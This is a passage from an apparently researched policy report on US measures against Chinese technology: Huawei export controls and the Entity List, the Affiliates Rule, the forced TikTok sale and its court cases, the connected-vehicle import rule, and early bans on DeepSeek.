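Huawei has spent heavily to replace what it lost. It spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 percent of revenue, according to Huawei (2026). TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026) reported that HarmonyOS, Huawei's replacement for Android, had more than 10 million registered developers by the end of that year, and that more than 36 million devices were running its two latest versions. That many devices is enough to keep developers interested in China, but it is far fewer than the phones Huawei used to sell in a single year.

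### The cost to American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looks at American suppliers. It uses records of supply relationships to identify those whose Chinese customers had come under export controls, and compares how they fared with how other American firms did.

The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell relative to those of the other firms. They became more likely to stop supplying Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. But the economists found no evidence that the suppliers moved their business back to the United States or to friendly countries.

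The study covers controls on many Chinese companies, so it does not isolate the effect of blacklisting Huawei, and a fall in share prices partly reflects investors' fears about the future. It measures costs to Americans but not the benefit to US security. Still, it shows that a blacklist can reduce far more trade than it formally restricts, because suppliers may decide that other Chinese customers are also too risky. The lost revenue would have paid for some of the research that the "run faster" strategy depended on.

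### Ascend: from phone chips to AI

Huawei also designs AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, so losing TSMC affected Huawei's AI business as well as its phones. SMIC later took over production but struggled to make enough working chips.

By September 2026, Huawei was planning to release the Ascend 960 commercially in 2027 and looking for customers as far away as Malaysia and Egypt, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the version for training models would arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. ServerNews reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, although Huawei conceded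 that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to get. Nvidia's sales in China are weak partly because US rules limit what it can offer there.

Rough estimates suggest that Huawei's AI chips remain far behind Nvidia's in quality. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, put the Ascend 910C at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip when running language models. On one kind of low-precision arithmetic, it had about a seventh of the capacity of Nvidia's much newer B300. Hart also cited a projection that Ascend would hold about 60 percent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. Huawei can evidently lead its home market with chips that would struggle in an open one, and the restrictions give Chinese customers a strong reason to help improve them.

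### The trouble with a list of names

The law firm White & Case's *US Designates Huawei to Entity List, Issues Temporary General License* (2019) pointed out that the original Entity List entry did not cover separately incorporated Huawei affiliates that were not on the list themselves. BIS therefore had to keep adding affiliates. The total rose from 68 in May 2019 to 114 in August 2019 and 152 a year later, when BIS added Huawei's cloud companies in about a dozen countries. Registering a new company can take days, while BIS needs evidence, a committee vote and a published rule to list one.

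A company can also change its name. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a CSIS study by Koren and Spicher (2026), reports that BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the firm adopted new names. A blacklisted company can also sell part of its business. After Huawei sold Honor, Honor could buy Qualcomm's chips and use Google's apps again. The sale was legal, and Huawei did lose the business, but much of the expertise that BIS had been trying to cut off from parts now belonged to a company that could buy them.

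Sales through intermediaries are harder to catch. In October 2024 TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's newer Ascend processors, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had already cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, after the chips had left the factory.

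BIS has since relied less on listing companies by name to control advanced chips. Chipmakers must presume that certain advanced chips from designers without approved status are restricted, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An unknown designer must therefore show that its order is harmless, even if BIS has not found a connection to Huawei.

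### The affiliates rule and its suspension

In September 2025, BIS tried to solve the problem of new subsidiaries across the whole Entity List with its Affiliates Rule. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule added together the stakes of different listed owners when applying its 50 percent threshold. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm was restricted because the total was 55 percent.

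The restriction also passed down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns half of firm B, and firm B owns half of firm C. The listed company's economic share of C is only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5), but C is restricted because B is. The rule did not cover a firm whose listed owner held 49 percent, or an intermediary with no listed owners. It would have covered new Huawei subsidiaries, but not Honor after its sale, or Sophgo if it was telling the truth.

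Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone, but BIS expected only 245 fewer licence applications during the year it suspended the rule, according to the Federal Register (2025). Most of these companies probably bought little that needed an American licence, or their suppliers would have stopped selling to them rather than apply for one. Exporters would still have had to investigate who owned their customers, which is often difficult in China.

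China retaliated, and after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan in October 2025, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. BIS also stopped adding names to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher found that it had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but by 26 June 2026 had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008. They argue that the list becomes less useful when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. Six of the first seven export enforcement actions of 2026 involved Entity List violations, so BIS was still enforcing the existing entries.

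BIS seems to have had candidates to list during the pause. The committee had approved new entries that BIS did not publish, and the companies awaiting action included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). One source said that Russian drones recovered in Poland contained parts from companies the government had identified but not listed. An approved entry has no legal effect until BIS publishes it, so suppliers could keep treating these companies like any other customer.

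The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days earlier, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that on 9 November China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, citing the latest round of trade talks.

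## TikTok: forcing a change of ownership

Huawei was vulnerable to export controls because it needed American technology to make its products. TikTok, a short-video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was already on Americans' phones, and export controls could not remove it. US officials also had different fears about TikTok. They worried that ByteDance could collect data on Americans and choose which videos they saw, and denying the company a component would not stop it from doing either.

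TikTok opens on a feed of videos that an algorithm picks for each user, based on what they have watched, followed and commented on. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the app had more than 170 million American users, and ByteDance developed the algorithm in China. Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work and give the government access to the private data they hold. The Chinese government might therefore obtain the data that trained the feed, or get ByteDance to promote or suppress a subject without users noticing. A new owner could in principle remove both dangers while letting Americans keep the app.

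### Two orders in August 2020

President Trump ordered a ban and a forced sale within days of each other. The first order used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance and left the commerce secretary to specify which ones. The secretary's list, published in September, included offering the app for download and hosting it on American servers.

The second order told ByteDance to give up any property that supported TikTok's American operations and the data it had collected from American users. It relied on a separate law on foreign investment, under which the president can undo a foreign takeover of an American business even years later. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies, reviews such takeovers. The committee could review TikTok because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok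 the next year.

ByteDance challenged the forced sale in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court never ruled on the challenge, because it paused the case in February 2021 so that the new Biden administration could review the order and negotiate.

### The Berman Amendment

Two federal courts blocked the ban before its prohibitions took effect, largely because of the Berman Amendment. Congress added the amendment to IEEPA in 1988, after customs officers had been seizing books and magazines from countries under embargo. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". Congress widened it in 1994 to cover every format and medium.

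In *Marland v. Trump*, three people who made TikTok videos for a living sued in Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone found that their videos were informational materials, much like the films and photographs that the amendment lists, and that they crossed borders whenever a foreigner watched them. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. But the amendment also covers indirect restrictions, and banning the services that carry the videos blocks the videos too. Judge Carl Nichols reached a similar conclusion in TikTok's own case in Washington.

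These rulings were preliminary, and no higher court reviewed them, because President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 and told Commerce to examine foreign apps under the ICTS rules instead. The amendment limits only IEEPA, so it did not protect TikTok from the foreign-investment order or from a new act of Congress. Opponents of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would still invoke the amendment.

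### Project Texas

During 2021 and 2022 ByteDance tried to persuade the government to let it keep TikTok. It offered a plan called Project Texas, after the home state of Oracle, the American software company that would help to run it. The plan had four main parts:

1. Oracle would store American users' data on servers in the United States.
2. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control access to the data, under directors whom the government had approved.
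3. Oracle would inspect TikTok's source code for anything suspicious.
4. The government could suspend the service if the company broke the terms.

ByteDance started to carry out the plan without waiting for approval, but officials decided that it did not go far enough, partly because of the size of the code. According to a letter from the Democratic senator Markey (2026), a Justice Department official told the courts in 2024 that TikTok ran on an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. The official said that even a complete review could not show that ByteDance would use a feature only for "benign commercial ends". Code that makes some videos more prominent looks the same whether its author wants to sell advertisements or spread propaganda.

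According to the government, ByteDance had also refused to stop sending American users' data to China to train the algorithm. In December 2022, TikTok confirmed that ByteDance employees had obtained data on journalists who covered the company. Congress banned the app from federal government devices that month.

### The act of 2024

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The House had approved an earlier version by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate passed the final text by 79 to 18 in a package that included military aid for Ukraine and Israel.

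ByteDance was largely beyond the reach of American courts, so the act penalised the American companies it depended on. From 19 January 2025, it would be illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States, or to host it there. Users would not be breaking the law and would still have the app on their phones, but without servers or updates it would soon stop working properly. An app store or host that disobeyed faced a fine of up to $5,000 per American user. With 170 million users, the maximum fine would be $850 billion, about twice Apple's annual revenue. TikTok's dependence on two app stores and a handful of hosting companies gave the US government a chokepoint, much as TSMC's dependence on American machines had.

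ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which required the president to find that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the American business had no "operational relationship" with its former owner. To meet the ownership part of the first condition, owners from China or other adversary countries had to hold less than 20 percent between them. An operational relationship included any cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm or any agreement to share data. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

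The act named ByteDance and TikTok, but the president can also apply it to another app if he finds that the app poses a significant threat to national security. The app must let users share content, have more than a million monthly users and be run by a company under a foreign adversary's control. Apps mainly for product or travel reviews are exempt.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts usually apply one of two tests to such a claim. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. It requires only that the law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

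In December 2024 the appeals court in Washington upheld the act (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). The majority assumed that strict scrutiny applied and accepted the government's two aims of protecting data and preventing covert manipulation of the feed. Judge Ginsburg wrote that the government had acted "solely to protect that freedom [free speech] from a foreign adversary nation" (Fortune, 2024).

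The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline. No justice dissented, but the reasoning was narrower than the appeals court's. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the act regulated who controlled TikTok and did not regulate what anyone could say there. It held that the government had an important interest in stopping China from collecting data on 170 million people, and that a ban ByteDance could avoid by selling TikTok was not much broader than that interest required.

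The court did not rule on whether preventing manipulation of the feed could justify the law. TikTok's lawyers argued that this second aim concerned content, so the law should face strict scrutiny. The justices answered that Congress would have passed the law to protect users' data alone. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", and he was glad that the court had not endorsed the second aim.

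Critics objected that the government had given the courts secret evidence and withheld it from TikTok's lawyers. The House committee that warned about Huawei in 2012 had also kept part of its case in a secret annex. In the TikTok case, the justices answered the objection by relying only on the public record, and Gorsuch said they had "no business considering" the secret evidence. The public record did not have to prove much, because the justices deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, even if it had not yet done so. TikTok called this unlikely because China had better ways of getting information, but even if that is true, the prediction could still be reasonable.

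The free speech objection is stronger. A ban would have closed a platform to which Americans uploaded 5.5 billion videos in 2023, and the usual American remedy for foreign propaganda is to answer it with more speech. But that does little to protect personal data. A user who gives TikTok access to a phone's contact list also shares the names and details of people who never agreed to it, and a warning label would not protect them. The court therefore relied on the strongest argument for the act when it based its decision on data. It left open whether the government may force the sale of a platform only because of what its foreign owner might show people.

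### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut itself down in the United States on 18 January 2025 and returned within hours, after President-elect Trump promised more time. He had tried to ban the app in 2020 but later campaigned on saving it. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act for 75 days. He issued four more orders, one in April, one in June and two in September. The sale closed 368 days after the original deadline.

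None of the orders met the conditions for an extension, according to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing by opponents of the eventual deal. Trump never certified that binding agreements were in place, and the second order took the total delay past 90 days.

App stores and hosts needed more assurance than a presidential order gave them, because a later administration might still try to collect the fines. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore sent them letters. In the letter to Apple, the Justice Department said that the company had "committed no violation" and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. The department released the letters in July 2025, and the journalist Charlie Savage reported that other recipients included Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile.

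Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called the theory behind the letters radical because it would let a president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient. The administration argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs. Prosecutors do have wide discretion over whom to sue, and the delay let millions of people keep using the service while talks went on. But discretion explains only a decision not to sue, and Bondi also told companies that conduct Congress had made illegal was lawful. The administration also undercut the government's argument in court that the danger was urgent enough to justify closing the platform, since it could apparently wait a year.

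### The joint venture

ByteDance and a group of investors set up the TikTok USDS Joint Venture on 22 January 2026. USDS stands for "U.S. Data Security", the name of the Project Texas subsidiary. The terms below come from the venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

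| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares | Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15 percent each, ByteDance 19.9 percent and other investors 35.1 percent |
| Board | Seven directors, most of them American; one is Shou Chew, chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business |
| Algorithm | ByteDance licenses it to the venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American data |
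| User data | The venture controls it and Oracle stores it |
| Content moderation | The venture decides |
| Advertising, online shopping, marketing and links with TikTok abroad | ByteDance's American subsidiaries run them |

Most of the 35.1 percent belongs to affiliates of firms that had already invested in ByteDance. These include American firms, so their shares do not count towards the 20 percent limit, but they may have reason to care about ByteDance's profits as well as the venture's.

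ByteDance may have had little choice about keeping the algorithm. In August 2020, three weeks after Trump's first order, China added recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which allowed Beijing to block any sale that included it. Trump later publicly thanked President Xi for approving the deal. Each government had used export or investment law to stop the other from deciding TikTok's future alone.

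Fortune (2026) noted that the deal closely resembled Project Texas, the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main addition was the change in shareholders, which in theory gives the people guarding the data a reason to resist ByteDance. Oracle was again storing the data and helping to inspect the code, though its estimate that the inspection would take three years had contributed to the failure of the earlier plan.

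### What the sale achieved

The new arrangement probably protects data better than the old one, but outsiders cannot easily check. The venture's chief lawyer told the White House in March 2026 that ByteDance's staff and systems could not directly access the protected data. An anonymous former employee who joined the *Tan* lawsuit alleged that the venture's data scientists wrote searches with help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often sent the results back for testing. Both accounts could be true, because a ban on direct access does not stop the venture's staff from passing on results. The employee described aggregated data, which would be much less useful for blackmail than one official's messages or movements.

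Privacy advocates thought the effort was too narrow. *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025) pointed out that TikTok was one of many companies abusing Americans' data. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* added that restricting a single platform drives users to others that may have less oversight. Defenders can reply that, as the justices said, Congress need not solve a problem all at once, and that the 2024 package also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

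The sale did less about influence over the feed. The venture has the final say on moderation, and it can retrain the algorithm on data from American users only. But retraining changes what the system has learned about viewers' tastes, and it may not change the code that sets which tastes are rewarded. Markey complained in May 2026 that the venture had not explained how much of the system it would retrain. He also warned that if ByteDance hid a malicious change in an urgent security update, the venture would have to choose between installing the update unread and leaving users exposed. Markey had opposed the 2024 act, so he was not simply defending a law he had backed. But the government had never publicly shown that Beijing had manipulated the American feed, so it is hard to know how much there was to fix.

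The deal looks weakest on the act's demand for a clean break with ByteDance. ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake is just under the limit. But Congress also prohibited "any operational relationship", and ByteDance licenses the algorithm, sells the advertising and has an executive on the board. The House Republican Policy Committee defended the deal by saying that the venture would control the operation of the algorithm and the code. That argument has some force if ByteDance handed over a copy once and then withdrew, but much less if it keeps supplying updates. The venture has not published the licence, so it is unclear which arrangement applies. TikTok's own lawyers told the appeals court in 2024 that engineers at a separate American company would need ByteDance's software tools, and that the act prohibited this.

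Government lawyers accepted the separation when they considered whether officials could use the app at work. The 2022 ban for government devices covers apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) interpreted "owned" as requiring a controlling stake, in the sense that people call Mark Zuckerberg, but not an ordinary shareholder, the owner of Meta. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed this reading. The reading is respectable in company law, but the lawyers took their facts about the venture from its own chief lawyer and conceded that different facts could call their conclusion into question. The White House budget director allowed TikTok back on government devices on 10 August in a one-paragraph memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

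The deal kept the app available, which was Trump's stated aim by 2025, but the campaign against TikTok had begun over a different fear. The venture counted more than 200 million American users in January 2026.

### The price and the buyers

The deal valued TikTok's American business at $14 billion, while analysts had valued it at $40 billion to $50 billion. The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* alleges that the White House chose the buyers and turned away a $20 billion bid from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt. It also lists the buyers' ties to the president. For example, MGX had used a cryptocurrency from the Trump family's company for a $2 billion investment, and the founder of Susquehanna, whose affiliate bought a stake, had given $16 million to a group supporting Trump.

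These are claims in a lawsuit, and the prices are not strictly comparable. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses, so the new investors did not buy everything the analysts had valued. McCourt had offered to take TikTok without its algorithm, which would have made it easier to separate the app from ByteDance but might have made the app worse for users. Still, the act let the president decide whether a sale qualified and did not require an auction. A president who can both suspend an $850 billion penalty and approve the buyer has great power over who gets the business, whatever his motives.

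Two of the plaintiffs own shares in TikTok's rivals, Alphabet and Meta, and the third is the former employee. The government asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. It argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, more than 90 days after Trump's order of 25 September 2025, and had not suffered the kind of harm needed to sue. In July the appeals court left both questions to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still open in mid-November. If those judges accept either argument, they can dismiss the case without deciding whether the joint venture satisfies the 2024 act.

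## Connected vehicles and Chinese AI models: banning imports by country of control

The Commerce Department used Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed on 15 May 2019, to keep Chinese technology out of American cars. It needed no new law, whereas forcing the sale of TikTok took an act of Congress. The order rests on IEEPA, as did the blocked TikTok ban. That law exempts informational material, but a car's modem is much harder to describe that way than a video is.

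### Who counts as foreign-controlled

The order declared a national emergency, which the president must renew every year, and gave the commerce secretary the powers behind the ICTS rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the rule on connected cars, sets out two findings the secretary must make before banning a transaction. The first is that the technology comes from someone tied to a foreign adversary. The second is that the transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage to American communications technology, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. The last kind of risk is so broad that in practice the tie to an adversary matters most.

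A foreign adversary is a government or person with a record of conduct that seriously harms US security. When BIS issued the connected vehicle rule, Commerce's list of foreign adversaries consisted of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

The order applies to technology from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" an adversary, a phrase that CISA's *Executive Order 13873 on Securing the ICT and Services Supply Chain* also quotes. Commerce's regulations define this to include:

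- people who act on an adversary's orders, wherever they are;
- citizens and residents of an adversary country, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents;
- organisations that have their headquarters, main business or legal registration there;
- organisations anywhere else that any of these people can control, whether through votes, board seats, contracts or other means.

An American company's Chinese subsidiary counts as Chinese. The test for control sets no fixed ownership percentage, unlike the Affiliates Rule (50 percent) and the TikTok act (20 percent). A shareholder with 30 percent might control one company and have little influence over another, so a firm cannot always tell its status from its list of shareholders.

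### One company or a whole class of goods

Commerce first used these powers to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and installs frequent updates. Commerce investigated Kaspersky and rejected the safeguards it proposed. Kaspersky had to stop new American sales on 20 July and stop sending updates on 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software, but it soon becomes useless without updates. The government had already ordered federal agencies to remove it in 2017.

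To ban a single company, Commerce has to make a case against it, and may have to start again if another firm takes over the business. The order also lets Commerce decide in advance that a whole class of technology is too risky if it comes from an adversary. Such a ban applies even to suppliers BIS has never heard of, which avoids the trouble it had keeping up with Huawei's affiliates. But BIS no longer has to show that any particular supplier is dangerous, and harmless suppliers have to ask for permission.

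### What the car rule bans

In March 2024 BIS asked for comments on six systems in connected cars, including operating systems, driver assistance and battery management. Most of the 57 responses urged the agency to regulate less, and it settled on two systems.

BIS restricts both hardware and software for vehicle connectivity systems, but only software for automated driving systems. A connectivity system lets a car communicate with the outside world by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz. This covers mobile, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and some satellite connections, but leaves out most key fobs. An automated driving system can do all the driving for at least part of a journey, so ordinary cruise control does not count.

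As officials had with TikTok, BIS feared that Chinese and Russian companies would have to help their governments' intelligence services, which could then collect data from American cars or control them remotely. BIS also pointed out that China had already planted malware in American infrastructure networks. That malware is good evidence that Beijing prepares for sabotage, though it was not delivered through cars.

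| Prohibition | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Importing connectivity hardware with Chinese or Russian ties, alone or in a car | Parts importers and carmakers | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |
| Importing or selling cars that contain connectivity or automated driving software with such ties | All makers of connected cars | Model year 2027 |
| Selling connected cars, even with American technology inside | Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |

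The software deadline comes first because a carmaker can replace code faster than it can redesign and test a physical part. A carmaker can keep using code that a Chinese supplier finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese or Russian company maintains it afterwards. The hardware ban exempts parts for warranty work and repairs on cars from before model year 2030.

Carmakers and hardware importers must file a declaration of conformity every year to certify that they have obeyed the rule. BIS had wanted each declaration to include a full list of the relevant hardware or software components. After companies commented, it reduced the information required in the declaration and told them to keep supporting records instead.

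A company that cannot comply can use an authorisation, which works much like an export licence. General authorisations cover low-risk cases without an application. BIS's draft rule listed cars for display or research and makers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles, but the final rule left BIS to publish general authorisations separately. In other cases, the company must apply for a specific authorisation, which may come with conditions. BIS can also send a carmaker an is-informed notice that a particular activity needs a specific authorisation, so it can now use these notices for imports as well as exports.

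### Two cars from one factory

Polestar is based in Sweden, and Volvo builds the Polestar 3, an electric SUV, for it in South Carolina. But the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of Polestar, so under the rule Polestar could not sell its connected cars in the United States from model year 2027 without a specific authorisation, wherever it built them and whoever wrote the software.

Polestar answered several rounds of questions in 2025 and was willing to discuss audits and where it stored its data, according to Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026). The company told its dealers that officials had said they were preparing to approve its application, but Commerce refused it in June 2026.

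Volvo, which Geely also controls, had received its authorisation a month earlier. The company said this followed talks about its "governance, technology and data security". Volvo's EX90 runs the same software as the Polestar 3, shares much of its hardware and comes off the same production line, so the different decisions probably reflect differences between the companies rather than the technology. *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* (Mannes and Shepardson) reported that Polestar had needed repeated injections of capital from Geely and its chairman, which may give them more influence over it. But Commerce has not published a reason, and Polestar was still asking for one in August.

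Polestar could have appealed to the under secretary who runs BIS, but said it would not. The United States accounted for only 6 percent of its sales in the first quarter of 2026. Even so, the ban put about $250 million of its 2027 revenue at risk, according to an estimate in Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models*.

### The cost of compliance

American carmakers need permission too. Ford writes the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it at the Chinese factory that builds the car, so Ford had to apply for authorisation to keep importing a model it already sold. General Motors plans to move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028, and has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027.

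AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) described the authorisation process as complex and opaque. Commerce does not publish applications or decisions, so carmakers cannot learn from their rivals' cases. Researchers at the Rhodium Group expect the hardware ban to be harder to comply with than the software ban. Teams in several countries often work on the same program, however, and before BIS finished the rule, an association of parts suppliers asked whether a single line of code would be enough to trigger it.

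The rule has affected who sits on a European company's board. Pirelli, the Italian tyre maker, warned that the United States might ban one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States.

### Measuring a ban on cars that had not arrived

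Before the rule, carmakers sold only a handful of Chinese-built car models in the United States, mostly under Western brands. Because the ban was preventive, the government avoided the expense of removing equipment it had already allowed in, as it had to do with Huawei. But prevention also makes the rule's success hard to measure. Huawei's revenue fell after BIS cut off its chips, whereas American sales of the Chinese electric carmaker BYD were close to zero before the rule and remain so. If no foreign government ever disables a car in the United States, it could be because the rule worked or because the danger was small to begin with.

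Countries that let Chinese cars in offer a better test. Chinese brands had 14.6 percent of the European market in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. If European investigators found that Chinese cars were sending sensitive data to Beijing, the American case would be much stronger. In late 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, reported that the Chinese manufacturer of one of its electric buses could reach the bus's battery and power controls over a mobile network, and could in theory stop it. Ruter found no misuse of this access, and many carmakers can send updates remotely, but its report shows that remote interference is technically possible.

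That evidence concerns a bus, but the American rule covers only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds. BIS said it left out heavier vehicles because their supply chains were complex, and promised a separate rule for trucks and buses soon. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had paused a measure against Chinese electric trucks and buses before a meeting between Trump and Xi. A bus carries more people than a car and a truck can do more damage, so the delay is hard to justify on security grounds.

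### From a rule to a law

Congress has been trying to turn the car rule into a stricter law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Connected Vehicle Security Act in July 2026 (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026), but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would need substantial changes. One problem was a clause barring vehicles from any company more than 15 percent Chinese-owned. Mercedes-Benz has nearly 20 percent passive Chinese ownership, and Senator Rand Paul held up the bill in September partly because of the risk to that company (Cappelletti and Tang, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*, 2026).

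Negotiators from both parties and both chambers announced an agreement in early December. The House planned to consider the bill in the week of 7 December, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House version, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*, would ban vehicles mainly designed or manufactured in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from 1 January 2027. It would also restrict some electronics in electric-car batteries, although BIS had dropped battery management from its own rule. A violation could cost $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The restrictions would last 15 years, and Commerce could extend them for five years at a time.

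Tariffs and the existing rule already keep almost all Chinese cars out, as Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026) noted. A law would mainly make the ban harder to undo. The current rule depends on a declared emergency that a president can end, and BIS can suspend its rules during trade talks, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States, so the bill's supporters have some reason not to rely on him to keep the ban.

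### Security or protection

The bill's sponsors openly cite economic motives as well as security ones. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" and warned that they would undercut the American market as they had in Europe. Senator Bernie Moreno spoke of "automotive fentanyl" and the loss of working-class jobs. Shutting out some of the world's cheapest electric cars will cost American buyers money.

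The United States already protected its carmakers with a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, which raises the cost of a car valued at $20,000 at the port to $40,000, before transport and the dealer's margin. The tariff doesn't replace the security rule, because it doesn't restrict the data a car collects after it is sold, and a Chinese company could avoid it by opening an American factory. Such a factory might satisfy politicians who worry about jobs, but it wouldn't solve the security problem.

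Several features of the BIS rule fit the security explanation better than the protectionist one. The rule burdens Ford and General Motors, which a purely protectionist measure would have spared, and it allowed Volvo to stay after talks about data. Refusing Polestar fits neither explanation well, since the company was too small to threaten US carmakers and used the same software as Volvo. The bill looks more protectionist than the rule because it bans cars based on where companies design or build them, as well as who controls the cars' connections.

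A security policy could instead set standards for every car, such as independent inspections and limits on where data may go. These would also catch careless American and European manufacturers. But a carmaker can change its software after an inspection, and officials had already rejected a similar plan for TikTok. The risk of later changes is a good reason to control who can send updates to a car, but a weaker reason to ban a Chinese-owned carmaker that has given control of its updates to an American company.

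### Chinese AI models

American restrictions on Chinese AI models began on government devices. In early 2025 the US Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, a chatbot from the Chinese company of the same name, and Texas banned it from state devices. In October 2026 the federal government barred all civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Officials said the models posed "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the chance that Beijing would obtain sensitive data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

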